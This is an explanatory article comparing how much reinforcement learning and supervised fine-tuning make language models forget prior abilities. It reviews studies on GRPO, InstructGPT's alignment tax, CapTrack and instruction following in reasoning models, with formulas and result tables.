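# When reinforcement learning makes a language model forget as much as supervised fine-tuning does

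## The claim that reinforcement learning forgets less, and what counts as an exception

A large language model is a neural network that, given a text, assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Developers first train it on a large body of text, then on narrower material so that it can answer questions, follow instructions, solve mathematics problems or use software tools. This further training changes the same internal numbers that the model's other abilities depend on, so a model that improves at chemistry may get worse at writing code. Researchers have studied this effect in neural networks since the late 1980s and call it catastrophic forgetting. Here, forgetting means a drop from the starting model's test scores on anything other than the target task.

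Developers have two main ways to train a model further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers it is given. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and is adjusted according to the score each one receives. In 2025 several research groups reported that teaching a model a new task with RL damages its other abilities much less than SFT does. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, denied that RL inherently resists forgetting, after experiments with models that read images as well as text. The experiments in *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) also trained models on one task after another, but showed only modest forgetting. How much these results conflict depends on what the original claim was and what RL is compared with.

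### What each method does to a model

An SFT step takes a question and a finished answer, often written by a stronger "teacher" model, and makes that exact text more probable. It does this by reducing the sum of −log p over the answer's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token based on the text before it. Suppose the teacher starts a sentence with "Observe", and the model gave that word a probability of 0.05. The loss on that token is about 3.0, and the upward push on the word's raw score (the number the network converts into a probability) is 1 − p, or 0.95. If the model had given the word a probability of 0.9, the push would be only 0.1. SFT therefore pushes hardest where the teacher's wording differs most from the model's own, whether or not the difference affects the answer's correctness.

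RL supplies no text to copy. In the variety that most of the recent studies use, RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer matches the known one. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It scores each answer against the other answers sampled for the same question:

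advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes four answers to a question and only one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. GRPO multiplies the push on each token's probability by the advantage of the answer it belongs to, averaging over the answer's length. It therefore pushes up the probability of every token in the correct answer, including any clumsy asides, and pushes down, less strongly, the probability of every token in the wrong answers, even where the reasoning was sound up to the last line. If all four answers had been right, or all four wrong, each reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question.

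Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the algorithm's biases. A single correct answer in a group of four earns 1.73. In a group of 64, the size DeepSeek used, a single correct answer earns the square root of 63, about 7.9, and a single wrong answer earns about −7.9.

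GRPO as DeepSeek published it also limits how far training moves the model in two ways. Clipping stops rewarding a change once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one leaves a narrow band around 1. A KL penalty in the training objective punishes divergence from a reference model, usually the starting model. Many later experiments leave out the KL penalty.

The difference between RL and SFT that matters most for forgetting may be the source of the training text. On-policy data are answers sampled from the current model, while off-policy data are answers from an older version of it or from another model. A teacher's text is off-policy, and answers the starting model wrote before the first update become off-policy once training is under way. With on-policy data, a word the model gives a probability of 0.001 appears at least once in four samples only about 0.4% of the time, so RL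 rarely has a chance to raise its probability. SFT raises it at nearly full strength every time the teacher uses the word.

### Measuring what a model loses

Two measures recur in this literature, gain and drop. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) defines the gain as accuracy on the target task after training minus accuracy before, and the drop as the average fall in accuracy over a set of other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative drop means that the model got slightly better at the other tasks. Because the drop is an average, a small one can hide a large loss on a single task. With five tasks, for example, the drop is 3.4 if four stay level and the fifth falls by 17 points.

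A fall in a test score is also an ambiguous thing. A model may still know the answer and present it in a format that the marking script does not recognise. For that reason some researchers also compare the models directly, most often through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one model's output probabilities lie from another's:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ), summed over all possible outputs y

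KL divergence is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and its value depends on the order in which they are compared. Suppose a starting model answers a question "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the trained model answers "yes" 90% of the time. KL(start ‖ trained) is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1), about 0.51 with natural logarithms, while KL(trained ‖ start) is about 0.37. KL(start ‖ trained) grows without limit as the trained model stops producing something that the starting model often produced, which makes it a natural candidate for tracking forgetting.

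### The two studies behind the claim

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025; ICLR 2026) trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, some with SFT and others with GRPO on the same questions. The SFT answers came from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics, with one correct solution kept per question, and from GPT-4o for chemistry. GRPO used a success-or-failure reward and no KL penalty. To test for forgetting, the researchers ran six benchmarks of prior abilities, namely HellaSwag and Winogrande (commonsense reasoning), TruthfulQA (resistance to common misconceptions), MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (following explicit formatting instructions) and HumanEval (writing code). They repeated the experiment with a robot-control model, training it to pick up a can and testing whether it could still open and close drawers.

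In all these settings, RL improved the target task while scores on prior abilities stayed nearly level, whereas SFT improved the target task but caused large losses in prior abilities. The contrast was sharpest in mathematics, where even a small gain from SFT came with a steep drop elsewhere. To check that the loss was more than a matter of format, Shenfeld and colleagues fed random Wikipedia paragraphs to SFT and RL models of similar target-task accuracy. They measured how closely each model's internal arrangement of those paragraphs matched the starting model's, on a scale where 1 means identical. The RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56. They argue that on-policy training settles on solutions close to the starting model, and that KL divergence from that model on the new task predicts how much a model forgets.

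The study compares only well-tuned models, which limits what follows from it. How much a model learns and forgets depends on settings such as the learning rate (the size of each update), so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings. The grid they list comes to 80 combinations for SFT and 10 for RL. They kept only the models within two percentage points of the best trade-off between new and old abilities, and drew a curve through those. This is a fair way to compare two methods, since neither can lose through careless tuning. But the result describes what RL can achieve when someone searches for good settings and measures prior abilities while doing so. A developer who trains one model and watches only the target task may get a run well below the curve, so a single RL run that forgets badly is compatible with everything in the study. The study also tested RL on language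 models only up to three billion parameters. At 7 and 14 billion, the researchers repeated only the SFT half, and those models forgot as before.

Chen and colleagues, at Princeton, worked with more models but reported single runs rather than frontiers. They started from Llama and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained to follow instructions. The target tasks were IFEval, MMLU and Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. After training a model on one task, they tested it on the other two, on the MATH benchmark, and on two sets of safety prompts. SFT made two passes over answers from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, keeping only the correct ones. GRPO sampled five answers per question and kept a KL penalty. The table gives the results for the two larger models.

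| Starting model | Target task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

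The clearest evidence for RL comes from the Llama model trained on MMLU. GRPO gained more than SFT on the target task and lost nothing on average elsewhere, while SFT gained 11.1 points on the target and lost 38.5 across the other tasks. RL also did better on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary conversation that counts how often a judge prefers the model's reply to GPT-4's. The Llama model won 41.6% of comparisons before training on Countdown. Afterward, it won 42.0% with RL and none with SFT.

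Lowering the learning rate for SFT on the starting model's own correct answers reduced forgetting, but the model then failed to reach the same target accuracy, even with ten passes over the data instead of two.

The IFEval results are less clear. SFT gained more than GRPO on both models, so the comparison of drops is not between equally well-trained models, and the Llama model did lose something under GRPO. Chen and colleagues also ran REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm without GRPO's within-group comparison. With REINFORCE on IFEval, the Llama model lost 7.7 points for a gain of 17.8. The Qwen model lost 2.9 points for a gain of only 5.7, which is about half a point lost per point gained, compared with less than a quarter of a point for SFT. These ratios are crude, since losses need not grow in proportion to gains. Still, one of the two papers that established RL's advantage includes a result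 where that advantage is hard to find.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Both founding studies apply SFT and RL to the same starting model and compare the results at similar gain, or as close to it as they can get. Only this design can show that one method forgets less than the other, but it has two weak points. The first is the difficulty of matching the gain. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared the methods on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with science questions as the target, and found that SFT learned the new task faster than RL but did more damage. If both methods stop after the same amount of training, RL may appear to forget less merely because it has not yet changed the model much. The second is the quality of the SFT run, because a poor teacher, too little data or too high a learning rate will make RL look good by comparison.

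Much of the evidence for harm from RL comes from before-and-after comparisons, in which researchers measure a model, apply RL, and measure it again, with no SFT run to compare against. DeepSeek's first use of GRPO is an example. DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B, which had already been through SFT, scored 46.8% on the MATH benchmark before RL and 51.7% after, and its scores on the three other mathematics tests rose by 4.2 to 6.4 points. If one of those scores had fallen, that would show that this RL run did damage, but not that continuing SFT to the same 51.7% on MATH would have done less. A before-and-after comparison can refute the looser claim that RL leaves prior abilities alone.

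Comparing released models is an even weaker test of method, though it often covers larger models than a university group could train. Such a comparison typically pairs a model that its developer trained with RL to reason at length with one that lacks that training, but the two differ in more than RL. DeepSeek's results include Math-Shepherd-Mistral 7B, which had RL and scored 33.0% on MATH, and MetaMath 70B, which had SFT on an enlarged set of problems and scored 26.6%. These models also had different training data and different base models, one ten times the size of the other, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the gap is due to RL. The same problem arises when the reasoning model scores worse. A pattern across many pairs from different developers is stronger evidence than a single pair, particularly if both models in each pair share a base, but it still needs testing in a controlled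 experiment.

### Three ways for the advantage to fail

The claim that RL forgets less than SFT is relative, but people often repeat it as the absolute claim that RL does not forget. A single result may count against either claim without counting against the other, so it helps to distinguish three situations that are all treated as exceptions.

RL may forget as much as SFT, or more. This would contradict the claim that RL forgets less than SFT, and establishing it requires a direct comparison at similar gains on the new task. Chen and colleagues produced an example in a simulation that replaced the language model with a single bell curve, which had to move from an "old" region, representing prior abilities, to a "new" one, representing the target task. SFT amounts to minimising KL(ideal ‖ model), which penalises the model for leaving out anything the ideal contains. RL with a KL penalty amounts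 to minimising KL(model ‖ ideal), which penalises it for producing anything the ideal lacks. When both had covered 90% of the new region, the SFT-like procedure had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old region and the RL-like procedure had lost 0.70. The order reversed when the model had two bell curves, one for each region, which the researchers consider closer to a real language model. Even then, RL began to lose the old region as they moved the new task further from where the model started. These are toy results, but they give a reason to expect that RL's advantage has limits.

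RL may also make a model lose abilities that SFT would make it lose too. The absolute claim, that RL preserves old abilities, then fails, but the relative claim, that it forgets less than SFT, still stands. Luo and colleagues report such a case. After they trained a four-billion-parameter model on five tasks in turn, its average on eleven outside benchmarks fell from 59.5 to 53.1 with GRPO, a serious loss, and to 44.9 with SFT. The drop from 59.5 matters more to a developer who needs the old abilities, while the gap between GRPO and SFT matters more to one choosing between methods. Many before-and-after studies may describe the same situation, but we can't tell without an SFT version to compare against.

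Finally, SFT may forget as little as RL because someone has improved SFT, usually by changing which answers it trains on or how many. If SFT on suitable data retains as much as RL, then RL's advantage came at least partly from its data. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SFT matched RL on reasoning tasks outside mathematics once it trained on as many sampled answers as RL had used. However, the paper measured how far mathematics training spreads to other subjects, and a model can do well on that test while losing abilities the test does not cover.

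## Chat models trained on human preferences

Developers saw RL damage language models three years before the studies that compared SFT with RL on mathematics and puzzles. The damage appeared when they turned models that merely continue a text into assistants that answer requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made its InstructGPT assistants from GPT-3 models. It calls the loss of ability an "alignment tax", which a developer accepts in exchange for a model that does what its users want.

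### A reward learned from rankings

A request for a short story about a frog has no correct answer that a script could check. OpenAI therefore trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking yields pairs, six for four answers and 36 for nine. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r, and its training minimises, for each pair,

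loss = −log σ( r(preferred answer) − r(other answer) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. A gap of 1 between two answers amounts to a prediction that a contractor will prefer the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 to a prediction of 88%.

GPT-3 first went through SFT on answers that the contractors had written. The resulting model then wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers, the reward model scored them, and an RL algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the model. GRPO is a later variant of PPO. Where GRPO compares an answer with others in its group, PPO compares its score with the score that a further network predicted. Ouyang and colleagues also applied a KL penalty, which lowers the reward of an answer that the model has made much more probable than the SFT model did:

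adjusted reward = r − β · log( p(trained model) / p(SFT model) ), with β = 0.02

This penalty is mild. If the trained model makes every token of a 200-token answer 28% more probable, the log of the answer's probability ratio is about 50 and the penalty is about 1. A reward advantage offsets that penalty if contractors would choose the answer over its rival 73% of the time.

### What GPT-3 lost

Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full GPT-3. But scores on several public benchmarks fell. The table gives the largest model's scores when each prompt included a few worked examples. F1 measures how much an answer's words overlap with the reference answer, and BLEU is a similar measure for translations.

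| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| QuAC, a series of questions about a passage (F1) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| DROP, reasoning over the figures in a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, commonsense (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

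Plain PPO lost more than SFT on every benchmark here except HellaSwag. Averaged across the five benchmarks, the loss was 10.2 points for PPO and 1.9 for SFT, though this average is crude because the scales differ. The average losses for PPO and SFT were 6.1 and 4.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters, and 4.0 and 2.4 at 6 billion. These results are the opposite of those in the 2025 studies.

These results are not a clean comparison, though. The PPO models had gone through a short SFT stage of their own, with some pretraining text mixed in, while the SFT models in the table trained for eight times as many passes. More importantly, contractors preferred the PPO models' answers to the SFT models', so PPO improved the answers more even though it also caused larger losses. Rougher settings may also have hurt the largest model. The researchers tried only two learning rates on it because they lacked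 computing power, and they scored its answers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters because larger ones could be unstable in training.

Some of the loss may come from the form of the answers. On HellaSwag, where the model picks from given options, the score fell only slightly. On the other four tests, the model writes its own answer. The scoring cuts that answer off at the first line break and compares it with a reference, so a fuller or more hedged answer loses points even when it is right. Worked examples show the model what kind of answer to give, and on DROP they reduced the fall from 14.5 points to 7.5. But the form of the answers can't easily explain all of the loss, because even with examples, scores fell by 17.8 points on SQuADv2 (20.6 without examples) and by 13.4 on translation (14.8 without).

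### Why old text worked better than a larger penalty

The last column of the table shows OpenAI's remedy, called PPO-ptx. During RL, the researchers alternated the reward-driven updates with ordinary next-word prediction on text from GPT-3's training data, using eight pretraining examples for every RL answer. This restored most of the lost scores and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's level, while the contractors' preferences hardly changed. The model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP and translation, and on SQuADv2 when the prompt contained no worked examples.

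Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, a larger KL penalty, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. They raised the penalty's coefficient, β, in steps to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, and measured the divergence from GPT-3 itself. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty compares the two models only on answers to customers' prompts, so it misses a change in how the model translates French if no prompt asks for a translation. The pretraining text is far more varied, and training on it pulls the model directly towards its old predictions on that wider range of text.

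This remedy is supervised learning on off-policy data, which later studies identify as a cause of forgetting. Here, though, the text came from the model's own past training, so imitating it reinforced old abilities instead of replacing them. Training took twice as long, and the smallest model lost much of its gain in truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, plain PPO raised the share of that model's answers that were both true and informative from 19% to 52%, while PPO-ptx raised it only to 29%. Training the smallest model on twice the usual number of RL answers pushed its SQuADv2 and DROP scores below GPT-3's again, despite the pretraining text.

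### Model size

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that their smaller models did much worse on a wide range of tests after RL on a learned reward, while their models of 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before on tests without worked examples and equally well on tests with them. RL on general helpfulness and harmlessness also made models already trained on code better at programming.

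Large models can forget too. Under plain PPO, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model lost 17.8 points on SQuADv2 and its 6-billion-parameter model lost 10.0, and the difference between them was larger on translation. OpenAI and Anthropic used different models, prompts and tests, so something other than size must determine whether a large model forgets. Anthropic also compared its model only before and after training, without an SFT run.

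### Forgetting by groups of abilities

Starting models have changed since then. A company that adapts a model today usually begins with one that its developer has already trained as an assistant, and it has more to lose than a score on reading passages. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, studied this situation at the information company Thomson Reuters with seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 4 to 80 billion parameters, which they trained further on legal or medical material. They sorted 28 benchmarks into three groups:

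- CAN covers what a model can do when someone prompts it well: knowledge, reasoning, use of a supplied text, and steadiness when a question is reworded or comes in another language.
- WILL covers what it does by default, such as whether it answers or refuses, how much it covers and how long it goes on.
- HOW covers execution: following instructions, producing a required format, using tools, keeping track of a conversation and citing sources.

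They report each change as a percentage of the starting model's score, so a change of −10% takes a score of 60 to 54.

Most of the study compares SFT, which they call instruction fine-tuning, with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO learns from pairs of answers as a reward model does, but it skips the reward model and adjusts the assistant directly:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( p(chosen) / p₀(chosen) ) − log( p(rejected) / p₀(rejected) ) ] )

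p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The loss falls as the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's rises relative to the same ratio under that copy. DPO is not RL in the sense used here, since the model never generates answers during training.

When the amount of data, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size were matched, SFT lowered scores by 12.66% on average and DPO by 2.71%. In the main runs, DPO improved five of the seven models more than SFT did on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, so learning less does not explain its smaller drop. DPO trained off-policy, on a fixed collection of answers, so sampling from the current model can't be the only way to avoid forgetting. Thede and colleagues attribute DPO's stability to its loss, which compares the model being trained with the starting model.

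The preliminary GRPO experiment trained three mid-sized models (Qwen 3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B) for one pass over about 41,000 legal examples, using a learned reward model for the legal domain. The table shows its results beside those of SFT on legal material. The SFT figures are averages for each model family.

| Ability group | SFT | GRPO with a learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| CAN | Knowledge and skills −4.3% (Llama), −11.3% (Gemma); other languages down by up to 29.4% (Llama) | Minor falls |
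| WILL | Attempting underspecified tasks −17.5% (Llama), −54.9% (Gemma); length of answers −35.8% and −39.3% | Minor falls |
| HOW | Instruction following −13.5% (Llama), −2.9% (Gemma), −2.1% (Qwen); required format −9.2% (Llama) | Larger falls for Llama, mainly in instruction following and required format |
| Average | −12.66% (matched comparison with DPO) | About −4% |

GRPO's average is close to DPO's and about a third of SFT's, which gives limited support to the claim that RL causes less forgetting even when the reward is learned. The averages come from different sets of runs, and the LegalBench scores cover SFT and DPO but not GRPO, so it is unclear whether the GRPO models learned as much law as the others. The SFT data may also have been poor. In a blind comparison on medical advice, a language-model judge preferred each of the seven SFT models to its starting model less than half the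 time, and the Llama 8B model won only 8.9% of its comparisons. Thede and colleagues also point out that some changes in WILL may be desirable, since a law firm may want shorter answers. Declines in instruction following and format are harder to justify, and they are where GRPO came closest to repeating the earlier losses.

### RL, the reward or the prompts

GPT-3's losses could have come from RL itself, from the learned reward, or from a set of prompts too narrow to exercise the model's other abilities. The best evidence against RL itself as the cause is Chen and colleagues' full AlpacaEval results, which give the percentage of comparisons each model won.

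| Starting model | Target task | Before | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 41.6 | 23.5 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 41.6 | 11.6 | 41.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 41.6 | 0.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 36.5 | 22.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 36.5 | 19.9 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 36.5 | 0.4 | 34.6 |

RL lowered scores by at most 1.9 points, while SFT lowered them by at least 14. The KL penalty does not explain the difference, since GRPO without it did about as well in nearly all of Chen and colleagues' other tests. But they taught a finished assistant a narrow skill and checked whether it could still converse, whereas OpenAI taught GPT-3 to converse and checked its narrower skills. An assistant can learn Countdown without changing how it answers anything else, but learning to be an assistant changes how a model answers almost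 everything, including questions about a passage. This fits the bell-curve simulation, where RL began to lose the old region once the new one was far enough away.

A learned reward could do harm that an automatic check does not. With an automatic check, GRPO stops pushing once every answer in a group is correct. A reward model gives almost every answer a slightly different score, so training keeps pushing towards higher scores even after the answers are good enough. InstructGPT shows signs of this. The researchers had told contractors to reward humility, and they suspect that this is part of why the model hedged on simple questions. When a TruthfulQA prompt told the 175-billion-parameter model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, 88% of plain PPO's answers were true, but only 38% were both true and informative. SQuADv2 and QuAC also let a model decline to answer, so a habit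 of caution would lower its scores there. No experiment isolates that effect, and the small average fall in CapTrack's GRPO run suggests that a learned reward need not do severe damage.

The prompts were narrow. More than 96% of OpenAI's training data was in English, which may be why translation fell so far, and only 2.6% of the customers' prompts were questions to answer from a supplied text. But the SFT models trained on even fewer prompts, about 13,000, from similar sources, and the largest of them forgot much less than its PPO counterpart, so narrow prompts alone can't explain the forgetting. They may have done little to preserve old abilities while the reward changed the model's style of answering. That would explain why broad pretraining text helped and a larger penalty on the same prompts did not.

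A direct test would train the same starting model on the same prompts twice, once with a learned reward and once with an automatic check. CapTrack's GRPO run used only a learned reward.

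## Instruction following after training for reasoning

In CapTrack's legal experiment, GRPO with a learned reward mostly damaged instruction following and output format. An automatic check on a mathematics answer is a narrower signal than a learned reward, because it ignores whether the model followed the user's other instructions, such as a 200-word limit or all lowercase letters. Developers use such checks to train reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. A reasoning model might follow instructions badly because training changed its weights (the internal numbers that hold its abilities), or because thousands of words of working separate the instruction from the answer. A lower benchmark score does not distinguish these causes, and a developer can address the second without retraining the model.

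### A benchmark of mathematics with instructions attached

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, built a benchmark called MathIF to test reasoning models on the kind of problem they were trained for. It has 420 prompts, each a mathematics problem with one, two or three instructions attached. The problems run from primary-school word problems to competition questions. A short program can check every instruction, for example to use no commas, to answer in fewer than 500 words, or to finish with an exact phrase. For a prompt with n instructions, let I(C) be 1 if the response satisfies instruction C and 0 if it does not. Then

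hard accuracy = I(C₁) × I(C₂) × … × I(Cₙ)

soft accuracy = ( I(C₁) + I(C₂) + … + I(Cₙ) ) / n

A response that satisfies two of three instructions gets a hard accuracy of 0 and a soft accuracy of 0.67. The benchmark averages each score over all prompts, and neither score depends on whether the mathematics is right. Hard accuracy can fall quickly as instructions are added. A model that satisfied each instruction 60% of the time, independently, would satisfy three together only 22% of the time. Qwen3-14B had the highest hard accuracy of 23 released reasoning models, at 50.7%.

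Fu and colleagues also used IFEval to compare three released reasoning models with the assistants they were trained from. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 90.4%, and the reasoning model trained from it scored 78.7%. In the other two pairs, both with 32 billion parameters, scores fell from 81.0% to 58.0% and from 80.0% to 57.1%. All three reasoning models were trained with SFT on written-out reasoning, with no RL for reasoning, so these large drops are not evidence against RL.

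### SFT and RL from the same starting models

The controlled experiment used about 40,000 mathematics problems and four starting models, general and mathematical versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. For SFT, Fu and colleagues had the reasoning model QwQ-32B write solutions and kept the 18,000 that were correct and not too long. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for a correct final answer. One variant added a bonus of 0.1 when the model used special markers to separate its reasoning from its answer, and another applied RL to the model after SFT. Each table cell gives hard accuracy on MathIF, then average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, both in percent.

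| Starting model | Before training | SFT | RL | RL with marker bonus | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10.00 / 1.21 | 7.86 / 4.20 | 9.52 / 14.58 | 10.95 / 11.17 | 7.86 / 12.54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.95 / 13.59 | 7.86 / 23.10 | 10.48 / 28.39 | 14.52 / 24.80 | 7.62 / 32.82 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 9.28 / 18.91 | 7.86 / 14.39 | 8.33 / 24.88 | 7.62 / 23.95 | 7.14 / 24.71 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 9.76 / 20.68 | 8.09 / 29.11 | 7.85 / 32.61 | 7.86 / 32.66 | 8.57 / 40.65 |

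Neither SFT nor plain RL improved instruction following on any of the four models, but on average RL reduced it less than SFT and improved mathematics more. SFT lowered hard accuracy by an average of 3.3 points and soft accuracy by 5.1, while raising mathematics scores by 4.1. RL lowered hard accuracy by 2.2 points and soft accuracy by 3.0, while raising mathematics scores by 11.5. RL lost more hard accuracy than SFT only on Qwen2.5-Math 7B, where the difference was one prompt in 420.

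Most of these losses may be due to chance. The models sampled their answers at random, and a score near 10% on 420 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a fall of one or two points is not clear evidence of a loss. Only the general 7B model lost clearly more than that, 8.1 points with SFT and 5.5 with RL. It also comes closest to allowing a comparison of the two methods at similar gains in mathematics. RL with the marker bonus raised its mathematics score by 11.2 points and lowered its hard accuracy by 1.4, while SFT raised its mathematics score by 9.5 points and lowered its hard accuracy by 8.1.

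The bonus may have helped if the program checks only the text after the marker, because a model that uses markers could then put commas in its working and still obey an instruction to avoid them. Fu and colleagues also observed that released models without such markers generally scored below others of similar size, which fits this explanation. However, the bonus made almost no difference for the mathematical models.

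The larger weakness is that these models could barely follow instructions before the training. They appear to be the pretrained versions, not assistants. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports an average hard accuracy of 50.1% on the same benchmark for Qwen2.5 assistants of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. A model that starts at 10% can't fall far, whichever method trains it. The experiment shows that RL on mathematics does not teach a model to follow instructions, and it suggests that RL does less harm than SFT, but it can't show how much an assistant would lose. SFT also lowered the mathematics score of Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B by 4.5 points, which suggests that this SFT recipe suited some of the models poorly.

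### The cost of reasoning before answering

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of reasoning by changing only the prompt, not the weights. They gave each model the same tasks twice, once asking for a direct answer and once asking it to reason step by step first. The tasks came from IFEval and from ComplexBench, which has 1,150 tasks whose instructions depend on one another, so failing one can mean failing those that follow. The first version of the paper covered 15 models, and the published version covered more than 20. In the first version, reasoning lowered the IFEval score of 13 out of 14 models and the ComplexBench score of every model. The table shows the percentage of instructions that seven of the models satisfied.

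| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, with reasoning | ComplexBench, direct | ComplexBench, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 36.0 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.9 | 31.6 | 44.1 | 38.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 |

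Llama 3 8B lost 16 points on IFEval when it was asked to reason, without any further training. That is about as much as some released reasoning models lost relative to the models they were trained from. The strongest models lost less than a point when asked to reason. Li and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, the same company's reasoning model, which scored 83.3% on IFEval, only 1.9 points below V3. The request to reason alone lowered V3's score by 0.9 of a point, and the researchers acknowledge that the two models differ in more than RL.

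Li and colleagues read the responses and found that reasoning helped with some requirements of form, such as producing valid JSON or using a rare letter a set number of times. It hurt when the model planned the content but neglected a simple word limit, or added a helpful explanation to a response that was supposed to contain only a quotation. They also measured attention, the weights a model places on earlier words as it writes each new one. In most cases, the model gave less attention to the instructions while writing its answer if it had reasoned first. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the model they analysed by layer, the average drop was larger where reasoning had made the response worse. This correlation does not establish that the lost attention caused the failures.

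Fu and colleagues inserted "Wait" and repeated the instructions after a model had finished reasoning and before it answered. Hard accuracy rose from 43.8% to 59.3% for Qwen3-32B and from 17.1% to 21.7% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained by SFT to imitate R1's reasoning. The weights stayed the same, so the models still had some ability to follow instructions that they had not been using. However, mathematical accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8% for the larger model and from 31.7% to 22.4% for the smaller.

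The two groups disagree about whether longer reasoning hurts instruction following. Fu and colleagues sorted responses by reasoning length and found that instruction following declined as length increased. This comparison doesn't separate length from difficulty, because harder problems tend to produce longer reasoning and the models also followed instructions less often on them. Li and colleagues found no meaningful relation between length and instruction following, though their prompts were not competition mathematics and probably produced a narrower range of lengths. Fu and colleagues have better evidence from an experiment that held the problems fixed. They made the small DeepSeek model keep reasoning by inserting "Wait" two to eight times, and its soft accuracy on primary-school problems fell steadily.

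They also ran GRPO on that model with different limits on response length, giving no reward to a response that ran over.

| Training | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 17.14 | 36.62 | 36.13 |
| Limit of 1,000 tokens | 19.05 | 39.88 | 28.73 |
| Limit of 2,000 tokens | 16.43 | 36.75 | 36.32 |
| Limit of 4,000 tokens | 16.91 | 35.87 | 40.03 |
| Limit of 8,000 tokens | 14.29 | 34.13 | 39.82 |

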